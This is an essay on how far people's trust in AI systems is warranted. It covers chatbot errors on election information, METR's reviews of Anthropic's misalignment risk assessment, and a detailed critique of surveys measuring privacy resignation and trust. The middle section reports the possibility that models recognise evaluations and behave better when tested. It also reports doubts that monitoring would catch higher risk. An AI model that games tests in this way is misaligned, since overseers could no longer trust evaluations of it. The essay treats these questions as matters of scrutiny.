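Voters need to know how often a chatbot's answers about elections are right, and the evidence AI companies publish does not always show this. Before the midterms, Anthropic (2026) ran more than 600 prompts to see whether questions about elections made Claude search the web, but a chatbot can search the web and still repeat something false. OpenAI and Anthropic also publicised partnerships that supplied their chatbots with trusted election information, but a partnership shows only what information a company has obtained. *We asked AI chatbots to make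 voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), reports that these partnerships did not prevent significant errors. The Post had six popular chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and the chatbots often went wrong by citing inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-written.

Reputation has a similar weakness. A company's well-known name is useful evidence if bad answers would damage it. But people may admire a chatbot because it writes good emails, and that reputation will survive wrong registration deadlines that nobody traces to the chatbot. It is therefore not evidence that the chatbot will fulfill the contract that matters to the voter.

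Outside testers can have interests too. The nonprofit's study included questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates in ten close races, which suggests that it worried more about one party's prospects than the other's. That worry is unlikely to have distorted its count of wrong deadlines, and anyone can compare a deadline with the official one. The Post also found frequent errors, using a different method on a different task. A reader who can't repeat either group's work can still reasonably believe both, because any mistakes they made would have had different causes.

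In her lecture, O'Neill asks who will guard the guardians. She thinks the question has no complete answer, because any check on a checker depends in turn on somebody's honesty and competence. An auditor can still give people reasons to trust or refuse trust, she argues, but only if the audit is good enough to reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness.

### An expert review with little to go on

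Voting deadlines are an easy case because there is an official answer. It is much harder to judge whether an advanced AI system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, a problem researchers call misalignment. Anthropic concluded in its own *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the argument.

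Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They described the evidence as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

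That last doubt matters most for the public. If the methods might have found low risk even when the risk was high, the finding is weak evidence. Someone reassured by it resembles the user who trusts the polished screen, since her confidence would not change with the facts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass one that it ought to fail. METR's reason for agreeing will also no longer hold as the models become more capable.

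Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions, so the published criticism is probably genuine. But if a company can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones it allows, so the absence of a damning review proves little.

The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they told readers that its monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way of knowing it.

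Two weeks later METR published a second assessment, this time of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had much fuller access, but there were limits on what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because it could help other AI developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several readings. Outsiders cannot follow METR's argument, so those who accept its conclusions are trusting its judgment.

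Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditors need more than access. She says there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful system might escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Until they do, she thinks outside checks will rest on expert opinion, and she wants the evidence made public so that others can dispute it.

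Other critics doubt the experts' independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

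Gyges's point about authority seems right: an invited evaluator cannot force a company to hand over a document. The point about social ties is harder to weigh. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that sometimes contradicts its host is more informative than one that never does, but it may still soften its tone or leave a question unasked, and outsiders would not be able to see either.

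An ordinary reader still has some reason to believe that the risk was low in the summer of 2026, but less reason to believe that anyone would have found out if it was not. Her trust should be tentative, and should fall if later models are more capable and the evidence is no better.

### Distrust, luck and divided trust

Several common cases do not fit on a scale from complete distrust to complete trust, though it is tempting to place everyone on one and hope that they move up it.

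A person who stops asking Claude about elections after it gives her a wrong deadline has warranted distrust, because the system's failure caused her attitude and she is better off for it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that developers should want users to distrust a system on any contract that it cannot keep, because users can then rely on it for the rest. Some institutions build in distrust, as when the law requires an outside auditor even if the bookkeeper is honest. Distrust also differs from having no trust. A person who distrusts an assistant expects it to fail, while a retired man who has never thought about the assistant on his phone has no belief about it either way.

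Trust in an AI system can be well calibrated and still unwarranted. Suppose a voter picks one of the better services because she likes its logo, and believes that it is right 93% of the time, which happens to be true. This causes no problem until the company switches to a worse model and she keeps trusting it as much as before. Conversely, someone who carefully checks twenty answers and by chance finds no errors will trust the service a little too much, but for a good reason. More checking would correct that person's trust, but nothing in the voter's habits would correct hers. A survey that compares people's trust with a system's record can detect poor calibration, but it must also ask about their reasons to detect trust that is accurate only by luck.

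People can also trust an assistant without trusting the company behind it, as many of the companion users Chiu and Foote interviewed did. The idea of separate contracts shows why this position is coherent. A user can expect the assistant to answer kindly and sensibly without expecting the firm not to misuse what she types. The two expectations rest on different evidence, so an average of them would describe neither. Her trust in the assistant and her distrust of the company may both be warranted, and she may still feel resigned about the company because distrusting it gives her no power over it.

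### Whether "reliance" is the better word

Some philosophers would object that nobody can really trust a machine. We rely on chairs, but we do not feel betrayed when one breaks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates Katherine Hawley's version of the distinction between reliance and trust with an example about lunch. If I have come to count on a colleague to bring me lunch although she never undertook to, I rely on her without trusting her, and I have no complaint if she doesn't bring it one day. If we eat together regularly, and she describes tomorrow's menu while I say how much I look forward to it, she may have made a commitment. In that case I can fairly feel let down and expect an apology if she brings nothing. On this view, trust requires someone who can make a commitment, and it is not obvious that a chatbot can.

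Jacovi and colleagues partly agree. They use "trust" only when people attribute intentions to a system, as people tend to do with AI, and accept that "reliance" may be the right word for other automation. Hawley might reasonably answer that treating a thing as if it had intentions does not give it any. A user who sees her chatbot as a loyal friend may forget that a company stores the conversation.

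The objection does help show where a complaint should go. A voter who missed a deadline because of a chatbot gains nothing from its apology, but she can ask what its makers promised. Anthropic tells users that Claude can make mistakes and that they should verify anything important with official sources, so anyone who relies on Claude alone for a deadline is relying on more than the company promised. How far this advice excuses a company that knows many people will ignore it is a separate question, and a fair one to put to Anthropic.

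Replacing "trust" with "reliance" throughout would blur the difference between trust and resignation. The account of warrant would still work, because one can still ask whether people rely on a system because it is reliable. But the claims clerk relies on her employer's tool every day, and so does a colleague who has tested it and thinks it excellent. Only the colleague relies on it because she expects it to do the job. "Trust" here means reliance with that expectation, and does not imply that the tool has made her a promise.

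## The two-statement test for resignation

A resigned person wants control over her data and thinks she cannot have it, so a test for resignation has to measure both. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication used two statements. One reads "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online." In the other, the respondent says she has "come to accept" that she has little such control. The researchers counted anyone who agreed with both as resigned.

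Turow, Hennessy and Draper, in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, asked 1,506 American internet users about the statements by telephone in February and March 2015. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, repeated the test in August and September 2022 with 2,014 adults, 95% of whom answered online. Both times the researchers mixed the two statements with others in random order so that respondents would not notice the link between them. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

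| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control | 84% | 91% |
| Have little control | 65% | 79% |
| Agree with both (resigned) | 58% | 74% |
| Overlap expected by chance | 55% | 72% |
| Smallest and largest possible overlap | 49–65% | 70–79% |

### How much the combined figure adds

In 2015, 84% of people wanted control and 65% said they had little. If the two answers were unrelated, about 55% of people (84% of 65%) would have given both by chance, and the researchers found 58%. The same calculation for 2022 gives 72%, and they found 74%.

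The separate percentages also limit the size of the overlap. In 2015 it could not exceed 65%, the share who said they had little control. It also could not fall below 49%, because at most 16% of people did not agree that they wanted control and 35% did not agree that they had little. Even if these were entirely different people, the remaining 49% would have agreed with both statements. By 2022 the possible range had narrowed to nine points.

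Anyone who knew the separate figures could therefore have guessed the share of resigned people to within three or four points. If 74% of adults want control and think they have little, then 74% still fit Draper and Turow's definition, whether or not the wish and the belief are related. But the combined figure gives little support to the idea that resignation is a distinct frame of mind, in which wanting control and despairing of it go together.

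In practice, the test mostly measures whether people believe they have little control, because so few say they do not want control. Of the people who said they had little control, 89% counted as resigned in 2015 and 94% in 2022. The share of all Americans who counted as resigned, 58% in 2015, is also easy to misread. EPIC's *Survey* (2015), a notice from an American privacy group, gave it as the share who believe they have no control over what marketers learn. The researchers had asked about having little control, not none, and 65% agreed. The 58% were those who also said they wanted control.

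Turow and colleagues also measured how many people were both resigned and worried about harm. In 2015, 72% of people disagreed that what companies know about them from their online behaviour cannot hurt them, and 41% were both worried and resigned. If worry and resignation were unrelated, 42% would be both, so resigned people were no more worried than anyone else. In 2022, 80% thought such knowledge could hurt them and 62% were both worried and resigned, compared with the 59% expected if the two were unrelated.

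The statement about wanting control is more useful as a check on adapted preferences. If people were getting used to surveillance by ceasing to want control, agreement should have fallen between the surveys, but it rose from 84% to 91%. A statement this general could still miss some adaptation, because people can agree with it without giving anything up. For *Divided We Feel* (2018), Turow, Hennessy and colleagues asked 1,499 adults by telephone how they felt about particular kinds of monitoring. When told that Facebook sends people ads based on the interests they express on their pages, 50% said they were unbothered and 43% said they were "creeped out". Many people who would like control in principle may not much mind a particular loss of it.

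### Taking the supermarket's discount

Marketers have long argued that people give up their data in a fair exchange for benefits. The advertising industry still takes this view. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Trust in AI Surges and Consumers Grow More Nuanced About Data Sharing* (2026) describes a "more pragmatic, tradeoff-driven approach" among 1,245 surveyed US consumers.

To test the argument, Turow and colleagues asked people in 2015 about three exchanges. Ninety-one percent disagreed that a discount makes it fair for a company to collect information about customers without their knowledge. Fewer objected to a store monitoring what customers do online in return for free Wi-Fi (71%), or using its information to build a picture of them and improve its service (55%). Only 4% accepted all three. When the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 5 and counted everyone whose average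 leaned toward agreement, the share who believed in tradeoffs rose to 21%.

Interviewers then asked people whether they would let the supermarket they went to most often collect information about all their grocery purchases in exchange for discounts. Of those asked, 43% said they would accept and 52% said they would refuse. Acceptance fell when interviewers named what the store might infer from the purchases, to 33% for whether the shopper tends to buy low-fat food, 21% for the health of someone in the family, and 19% for the shopper's racial or ethnic background.

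The researchers compared the people who took the offer with everyone else. Belief in tradeoffs correlated at 0.56 with accepting the various versions of the deal, which is strong for a survey. Resignation correlated at -0.01, which is essentially zero. The last column of the table below, calculated from the published percentages, shows this in terms of people.

| 2015 | Share of everyone | Share of those who took the offer | Of this group, would take it |
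|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 58% | 57% | 42% |
| Not resigned | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| Believes in tradeoffs | 21% | 32% | 66% |
| Does not | 79% | 68% | 37% |

Turow and colleagues reported the missing correlation openly, but they stressed that 57% of the people who took the deal were resigned and only 32% believed in tradeoffs. From this they argued that people who exchange data for benefits are more likely to do it "while resigned" than because they weighed costs and benefits. "While resigned" is accurate, but it doesn't explain why people take the deal. About nine in ten people are right-handed, so about nine in ten people who take a supermarket discount will be right-handed too, but being right-handed is not why they take it. A press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center went further than the data allowed, saying that most Americans disclose their data for discounts because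 they believe marketers will harvest it anyway.

The 2022 results support this explanation somewhat better. That year 47% of people would take the supermarket's offer, and 81% of them were resigned, compared with 74% of everyone. So about 51% of resigned people would accept, against 34% of the rest. Resignation was associated with accepting the offer this time, though not strongly. Turow and colleagues concluded that people who give up data are far more likely to do so out of resignation than because they believe in tradeoffs.

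This still does not follow. Of the people who took the deal in 2022, 81% were resigned and 50% believed in tradeoffs, so at least 31% held both attitudes, and the researchers did not ask which one led them to accept. The 17-point gap could also arise because some people are more likely to say yes to whatever a survey asks, and so would agree with both statements about control and accept the discount.

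The measure of belief in tradeoffs also has problems. Take a shopper who accepts the Wi-Fi exchange and the store's picture of her, but strongly objects to secret collection. Her scores of 4, 4 and 1 average 3, the midpoint, so the measure doesn't count her as leaning toward agreement, although she accepts both exchanges that a store could offer openly, as the supermarket does. Since 77% of people strongly objected to secret collection, the 21% counted as believing in tradeoffs probably leaves out many who accept open bargains. The strong correlation of 0.56 between this belief and accepting the supermarket's offer also means less than it seems to, because asking people whether exchanges are fair and then offering them one comes close to asking the same question twice.

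This also counts against the marketers' account. If most people thought the exchange fair, fewer should have balked once interviewers named what the store would learn. But people who don't weigh the exchange as marketers describe aren't necessarily resigned, and price may matter more than either that weighing or resignation. Turow told a reporter, in Deccan Herald's *Sharing data?* (2018), that a shopper without a supermarket card loses 15% to 20% on purchases. Someone who spends $150 a week would lose $22.50 to $30. She may take the card because she needs the money, without thinking the bargain fair or believing that the store would get her data anyway. In 2022, 52% of people said they sometimes feel they won't get the discounts they want unless they let companies take their data, which fits this explanation as well as resignation.

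### Whether better-informed people are more resigned

Ignorance of how data collection works, or of what can be done about it, does not seem to explain why people feel helpless. In 2015, Turow and colleagues gave respondents 13 true-or-false statements about companies' practices and the law. Half got six or fewer right, and those who got more right were more likely to be resigned. In 2022, 84% of people with more than a bachelor's degree were resigned, compared with 70% of those with a high school education or less. Resignation was also more common among people earning $100,000 or more (82%) than among those earning $30,000 or less (65%).

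These results are evidence against the view that resignation is ignorance, and against the hope that teaching people about data collection will by itself make them feel less powerless. Knowledge may even produce resignation, because someone who learns that a pharmacy may sell records of her non-prescription purchases without asking her has more reason to think she has little control.

The 2015 quiz was a poor way to show that knowledge and resignation are linked. On every statement except the one about fake emails from banks, the correct answer is the one that is worse for the consumer. For example, online stores may charge people in different places different prices, apps may pass on a user's location, and a privacy policy does not promise privacy. A person who knew nothing but assumed the worst about companies and the law would have scored 12 out of 13. Someone that suspicious would probably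 also say she had little control, so suspicion could explain both the high score and the resignation.

The 2022 quiz had 17 statements, and the reassuring answer was right on five of them. For example, all fifty states do require companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data, and social media companies do not secretly listen in through users' phones. Resignation was about as common among adults who passed this quiz (77%) as among those who failed it (74%). This comparison is cruder than the one in 2015 because it only divides people into those who passed and those who failed, but the similar rates are what one would expect if suspicion partly explained the 2015 result.

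Another 2015 finding fits the marketers' account better. Well-informed people were more willing to accept the supermarket's offer, including the versions that revealed more about them, and acceptance rose more steeply with knowledge among people who were not resigned. Someone who knows what a store can do with her purchases, thinks she could refuse and still accepts is the informed customer marketers describe. But in 2022 only 5% of adults passed the quiz and were not resigned.

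### Whether resignation really rose

Reissman's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, a 2023 Annenberg School article about the school's own survey, describes the change from 58% to 74% as a "large uptick" in resignation. Each survey had a margin of error of about three points, so sampling error cannot explain a 16-point rise. But the surveys also reached people in different ways and used different questions.

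The trend in resignation has two data points, because no figure has been published for the years between. The newspaper interview with Turow links a 2018 telephone survey to his research on resignation but gives no new percentage, and *Divided We Feel*, which reports on that year's survey, repeats the 2015 numbers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a sister institution, has surveyed Americans since, but its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers how they expect AI to affect the country and whether they think government regulates it enough.

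Moving from telephone to web changed some answers. Both quizzes included the false statement that travel sites must by law list the lowest air fares. The share of people who said they did not know whether it was true rose from 15% in 2015 to 49% in 2022. For a statement about whether online stores may charge different prices in different places, the share rose from 10% to 38%. Americans are unlikely to have forgotten so much in seven years. It is more likely that people guess more often when they have to admit their ignorance to an interviewer than when they can click on "don't know".

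The answers about having little control changed in an odd way too:

| "Little control" | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 31% | 26% |
| Agree | 34% | 53% |
| Disagree | 16% | 16% |
| Strongly disagree | 18% | 5% |

Strong agreement fell, so the whole increase in agreement came from people who agreed mildly. Strong answers also became rarer on the statement about wanting control and on all three statements about tradeoffs. Survey researchers have often found that people choose the ends of a scale more when they hear the options over the telephone than when they read them on a screen, so the switch to the web may account for much of this. But milder answering would only turn strong disagreement into ordinary disagreement, and total disagreement fell from 34% to 21%, so there must be some further cause.

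The wording of one statement probably changed between 2015 and 2022. In 2015, the statement was that the respondent had "come to accept" having little control. The 2022 report uses "accept" where it explains the test and "believe" in the table of results. The explanation repeats the 2015 report's description of the statements word for word, so "accept" may well be left over from the older text. The version that Turow and colleagues published in the *International Journal of Communication* has "believe" in both the text and the table, so the 2022 question probably used "believe".

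"Believe" is easier to agree with than "come to accept". A privacy campaigner who is furious about her lack of control could say she believes she has little, but might well refuse to say she has come to accept it. The newer wording fits Draper and Turow's definition better, since that requires only a wish for control and a belief that one has little, but it undermines the comparison with 2015. Most of the rise in resignation depends on this statement. If agreement with it had stayed at 65% while the wish for control grew as it did, the share of resigned people would have been about 60%, not 74%.

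A Pew Research Center survey also shows how much the wording matters. Dark Reading (2019) reported that 62% of Americans in the survey felt they could not prevent companies from collecting data about them, while roughly eight in ten said they had very little or no control over how companies use it. The gap of some 18 points between these answers is larger than the 14-point rise in agreement with Annenberg's statement about control. Pew's eight in ten also matches the 79% Annenberg found three years later. Either the belief was already that common in 2019, or questions phrased like Pew's get more agreement than Annenberg's "come to accept" wording did.

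A known weakness of the agree-or-disagree format is that some people agree with almost anything. The test counts people as resigned if they agree with both of its statements, so it includes all of these respondents. But there can't be very many people who agree with everything, because only 11% of people in 2022, and 8% in 2015, agreed that secret data collection is a fair exchange for a discount. Removing all of them from the resigned would still leave at least 63% in 2022 and 50% in 2015. A milder habit of agreeing is harder to measure and could add more people to the resigned group.

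The 2022 sample was also older. People aged 65 and over made up 22% of it, compared with 9% in 2015, and in 2022 older people were more often resigned (80% of those over 75, against 69% of those aged 18 to 35). The difference in age between the samples would add only about one percentage point to the overall share who were resigned.

Even on a cautious reading, about half of American internet users or more were resigned in 2015, and a larger majority was in 2022. Resignation probably rose, but the 16-point figure is too uncertain to rely on. A cheap way to check how much the wording matters would be to use "accept" with half of a new sample and "believe" with the other half.

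Facebook paid for the 2022 survey through a grant that Turow and colleagues describe as unsolicited and unrestricted, and Reissman says the company was not involved in the research. The findings are awkward for a company that sells advertising based on personal data, so they don't look like a favour to the sponsor. The Annenberg School paid for the 2015 survey itself.

### Resigned people who still have hope, or trust

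Many people who meet the test do not think that trying to protect their data is pointless, although the word "resigned" suggests that they do. In 2022, 53% of adults disagreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their personal data. Even if that group included every adult who was not resigned, the remaining 27% of all adults, more than a third of the resigned, would still be resigned people who think trying makes a difference. They may mean that they can withhold some information, as the users of AI companions did when they gave false names.

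Most resigned adults had not given up on politics either. Turow and colleagues found that 79% of adults considered it urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information, including 53% who called it very urgent, while 6% said it was not urgent at all. By the same arithmetic, at least 53% of adults were resigned and also considered regulation urgent.

Neither statement is about trust. In separate questions on the 2022 survey, 28% of respondents said they trusted the companies they visit online to handle their data as they would want, and 14% believed that companies could be trusted to use it with their best interests in mind. Turow told Reissman that most people who use the internet are giving their data to "entities that they don't trust". This is a fair description of the average American, but it does not show whether the people who did trust companies were resigned.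 Since 74% were resigned and 28% trusted companies with their data, anywhere from 2% to 28% of all adults could have been both resigned and trusting, and the published results do not narrow that range.

A person can agree with both statements and still trust the company that collects her data. Suppose a woman would like to decide what her supermarket records and knows that she can't, but trusts the store because in ten years it has never sold or misused her data. Her neighbour shops there too and also wants control she knows she doesn't have, but she assumes that the store sells all the data it collects. Both women are resigned according to the test. If the store started selling its customers' records and they found out, the first woman would lose her trust, but both would give the same answers to the two statements as before.

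## Survey designs that separate resignation from trust

The two-statement test cannot distinguish the trusting shopper from her suspicious neighbour. To separate resignation from trust, researchers can ask several questions about each attitude, ask people how well a system performs, let them opt out of it, or survey the same people again months later. No single method is sufficient, but a short questionnaire can combine them.

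### Scales that measure several attitudes

A scale is a set of statements that people rate, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers average the ratings so that one badly worded statement matters less. They also use factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, to see how many separate attitudes the scale measures.

Christoph Lutz, Christian Pieter Hoffmann and Giulia Ranzini built a scale of this kind for privacy cynicism and tried it on 1,008 people in Germany in 2017. In *Data Capitalism and the User* they divide cynicism into mistrust of online services, uncertainty about what the services do with data, powerlessness to influence it, and resignation. By resignation they mean roughly the conclusion that protecting oneself is pointless. That is narrower than Draper and Turow's idea, so "futility" is a clearer name for it here. Hrastović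 (2022), in *Paradox or cynicism*, a master's thesis on Croatian app users, sets out how each dimension related to people's skills, experiences and behaviour:

| Dimension | Better internet skills | Past privacy threats | More concern about privacy | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | No link | No link | More mistrust | No link |
| Uncertainty | Less | More | More | No link |
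| Powerlessness | Less | More | More | No link |
| Futility | Less | More | No link | Less protection |

Powerlessness was the most common of the four attitudes and futility the least common. People who felt powerless took about as many precautions as others, and people who worried took more. Draper and Turow's resigned person probably resembles the worried and powerless Germans more than the few who had given up on protection. The scale can also separate the two shoppers, since both would score high on powerlessness but only the neighbour would score high on mistrust.

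A single survey cannot show whether an attitude causes a behaviour or results from it. People who think protection is futile may stop trying, or people who never tried may decide afterwards that it would have been futile.

In 2023 Philipp Masur, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, registered *Revisiting the role of privacy cynicism in explaining privacy protection behavior*, a plan to repeat the German survey. The results do not seem to have been published. Masur and Ranzini did replicate three other well-known privacy studies in *Privacy calculus, privacy paradox, and context collapse*. They found that 32.5% of the original effects replicated exactly, while 67.5% were significant and in the same direction as before. This is a reason to trust the direction of the German results more than their size.

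Other researchers have tested the link between cynicism and protection, with conflicting results. Respi, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Lower cynicism, not higher literacy, promotes protective behavior*, surveyed 3,156 Italian internet users and found that less cynical people protected themselves more. Van Ooijen, Segijn and Opree (2024), in *Privacy Cynicism and its Role in Privacy Decision-Making*, found that people who felt more vulnerable to data breaches took more precautions if they were less cynical, but fewer if they were more cynical. Wang and Dienlin (2026), with Miriam Metzger, expected a similar pattern among 1,398 American social media users in *Disentangling the paradox of the privacy paradox on social media*. They found the opposite, with worry more strongly associated with precautions among cynical users than among the rest.

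These studies asked about different threats on different services, which may explain some of the conflict. The cynicism score may also contribute, because it averages four dimensions and can give similar high scores to people who behave differently. Someone who mistrusts every company and feels powerless may still block trackers out of anger, while someone who thinks protection is futile does nothing. A survey meant to find people who have given up should therefore report futility separately.

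Trust scales can hide differences between people in the same way. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 934 people in December 2025 for *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* and arrived at ten statements in three groups. Three statements concern capability, such as whether the tools perform consistently, four concern care and warmth, and three are conditional, such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs." The overall trust score is the average of the three groups.

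A resigned person could score high on this scale, largely because of the conditional statements. Someone who barely trusts an assistant can strongly agree that she would trust it more if it explained itself. The table gives invented scores, from 1 to 5, for two of the four users from the opening section: the claims clerk, whose employer makes her use an assistant she dislikes, and the accountant, who has checked her assistant's answers against her own books for months. Both think the tool is capable, and neither thinks it cares about her. The clerk wants explanations and sources, but the accountant doesn't need them because she can rely on her own checks.

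| Part of the scale (invented scores) | Claims clerk | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Care and warmth | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Would trust it more with explanations and sources | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Overall trust | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The clerk scores a full point higher on trust than the accountant, though only the accountant's trust is warranted. This problem may appear in Lai and her colleagues' own data. When they analysed the three groups of statements together, people who scored higher on the conditional statements used AI less often and for fewer purposes, as one would expect if agreeing with those statements partly expresses wariness. The clerk's pattern is probably not typical, though, because people in the survey who scored high on one group tended to score high on the others, and the overall score rose with use. Lai and her colleagues acknowledge that the conditional wording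 may produce a different kind of answer.

The scale also leaves out honesty. Lai and colleagues started with fourteen statements, including two about whether the tools are truthful, and dropped both because people answered them much like the statements about capability. That is a sound statistical reason, and it suggests that respondents did not sharply distinguish a capable assistant from an honest one. But without those two statements, users cannot report that they find an assistant both capable and misleading.

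### Asking how often a system is wrong

Calibration questions compare people's trust with a system's record, so the researcher needs figures on how often the system is wrong. In the October test of chatbots on voting logistics, Claude gave about 20 wrong answers in 60 and ChatGPT about 6. A survey could ask people who use both how many wrong answers they would expect from each.

The gap between a person's two estimates matters, as does the accuracy of each. If the real gap is 14, someone who says 12 for Claude and 5 for ChatGPT has noticed half of the difference, and someone who says 8 for each has noticed none of it.

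The experiment by Jones and colleagues is a laboratory version of this comparison that measures behaviour instead of estimates. Only the participants who saw the correct answers favoured the reliable assistant. A survey of ordinary users would probably find many who cannot tell good systems from bad, because they are not shown the correct answers.

People adjust their trust to the task. Besides their survey, Lai and colleagues drew on 68 short interviews with students and teachers at a high school. One participant worried little about accuracy when AI wrote fiction but was much more sceptical of AI-written news. Another used AI drafts for unimportant work and checked specialised answers against academic sources. The interviews contain no record of how often the AI was wrong at each task, so nobody can tell whether the participants' trust was well calibrated.

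People are also more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. A survey should therefore ask separately how many errors people expect and how often they check for them, or researchers will mistake higher stakes for lower trust.

Calibration questions, which ask people to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, cannot identify resignation on their own. A claims clerk who sees an AI tool's mistakes every day may know its error rate exactly, yet use it because she has to. Surveys can look for people who expect a high error rate but use the system daily and never check it. Something other than trust must explain their use, though it could be convenience as easily as resignation.

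Comparing people's estimates of an AI system's error rate with the measured rate works best for assistants, because researchers can put test questions to a chatbot. Banks rarely let outsiders measure how often a credit score misjudges people, and an applicant who guesses "one in ten" is mostly reporting how she feels about banks. Surveys should also offer "don't know", since otherwise some people with no opinion will pick a round number and look badly calibrated.

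### Offering a way out

Resigned people should switch when a real alternative appears, so a survey can describe one and see whether they would take it. An exit question might read: "Suppose another assistant were just as accurate, cost the same and stored nothing you typed. Would you switch?" The supermarket question of 2015 and 2022 let people refuse a discount but did not offer them an equally cheap shop that kept no records.

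Nearly everyone will take a free improvement, including people who are happy with what they have, so researchers add a price to learn how much people want it. In a choice experiment, they show each person several pairs of products whose price, accuracy and privacy vary at random, and use the choices to estimate how much of one feature people will give up for another. Suppose two assistants are identical except that one stores nothing and costs $3 more a month. If half the participants choose that one, the typical participant values the protection at about $3 a month.

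Norberg and colleagues found in a 2007 study, included in Hrastović's review, that people disclosed significantly more personal information than they had said they would. Answers to an exit question may therefore overstate how many people would leave. Researchers could measure any overstatement by giving some participants the real product and counting how many still use it a month later.

Real choices are hard to interpret too. Hrastović also describes an experiment in which Barth and colleagues (2019) had 39 students with technical training evaluate mobile apps as products. The students called security permissions important, but price, ratings and design counted for more when they decided which app to get. A student who believes that every app leaks her data has no reason to pay extra for one that promises not to. She would choose as an indifferent person does, and an advertiser would conclude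 that she cared less about privacy than she claimed.

When a survey offers people a choice between a cheaper app and one that promises more privacy, a follow-up question can separate resignation from willing acceptance: "Do you believe the other app would keep its promise?" Someone who believes the promise and still takes the cheaper app has made a willing trade or does not mind the loss of privacy. If they doubt the promise, they may be resigned. Without this question, the survey will miss the most resigned people, who do not believe that a real alternative exists.

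When people can easily refuse a technology, their worries seem to affect whether they use it. Wang and Dienlin cite a study by Meier and colleagues (2023) of a COVID-19 contact tracing app in Germany. Expecting benefits made people more likely to use the app, but this effect was weaker when their privacy concerns were high. The effect of attitudes is easier to detect with an app people are free to ignore than with a camera they cannot avoid.

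People rarely choose surveillance or scoring, so surveys about them need a different kind of offer. A survey could ask loan applicants whether they would wait a week longer for a person to decide. An applicant who accepts prefers a human decision but may not have felt trapped, so the survey must also ask whether she thought she could get one before the offer. The burden of waiting also matters, because an applicant with rent due on Friday may refuse to wait however much she dislikes the scoring formula.

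### Following the same people over time

A panel follows the same people over time, so it can show whether a person's attitude and behaviour change together. Some people are cautious by temperament, and they worry a lot and share little year after year. Because of them, a one-time survey would find that people who worry more share less, even if worry had never changed what anyone shared.

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model deals with this by splitting each answer into three parts:

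*answer = average + usual difference + change from usual*

The average is the mean for everyone in that round, or wave, of the survey. The usual difference, which statisticians call the random intercept, is how far a person normally stands above or below the average. The change from usual is whatever remains. Suppose a woman rates her privacy concern at 4.42 on a five-point scale when the average is 3.62. If she normally stands 0.5 above the average, she is 0.3 more worried than usual, since 3.62 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 4.42. The model then tests whether a change from usual in one thing, such as concern, predicts a change from usual in another, such as sharing, in the next wave. These predictions are called cross-lags. The model needs at least three waves, so it could not be applied to a panel like the one in *Exploring Motivations for Online Privacy Protection Behavior* (Boerman, Kruikemeier and Zuiderveen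 Borgesius, 2021), which surveyed 928 people twice.

*A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox* (Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, 2023) applied the model to 1,403 German internet users, who filled in paper questionnaires in three waves, six months apart, from May 2014 to May 2015. They reported how worried they were about companies, intelligence services and strangers getting their data, how often they shared ten kinds of personal information online, such as their address or health, and how sensible they thought it was to share each one. The table gives the strength of each link, from 0 for no link to 1 or −1 for a perfect one.

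| | Concern and sharing | Thinking it sensible and sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, over all three waves | −0.09 | 0.66 |
| Within one person, first wave | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Within one person, six months later | 0.01 | 0.00 |

More concerned people shared slightly less than others, and people also shared slightly less at times when they were more concerned than usual. Neither concern nor attitude predicted sharing half a year later. An extra analysis with one-year gaps, which used later waves up to 2017, gave mostly the same results.

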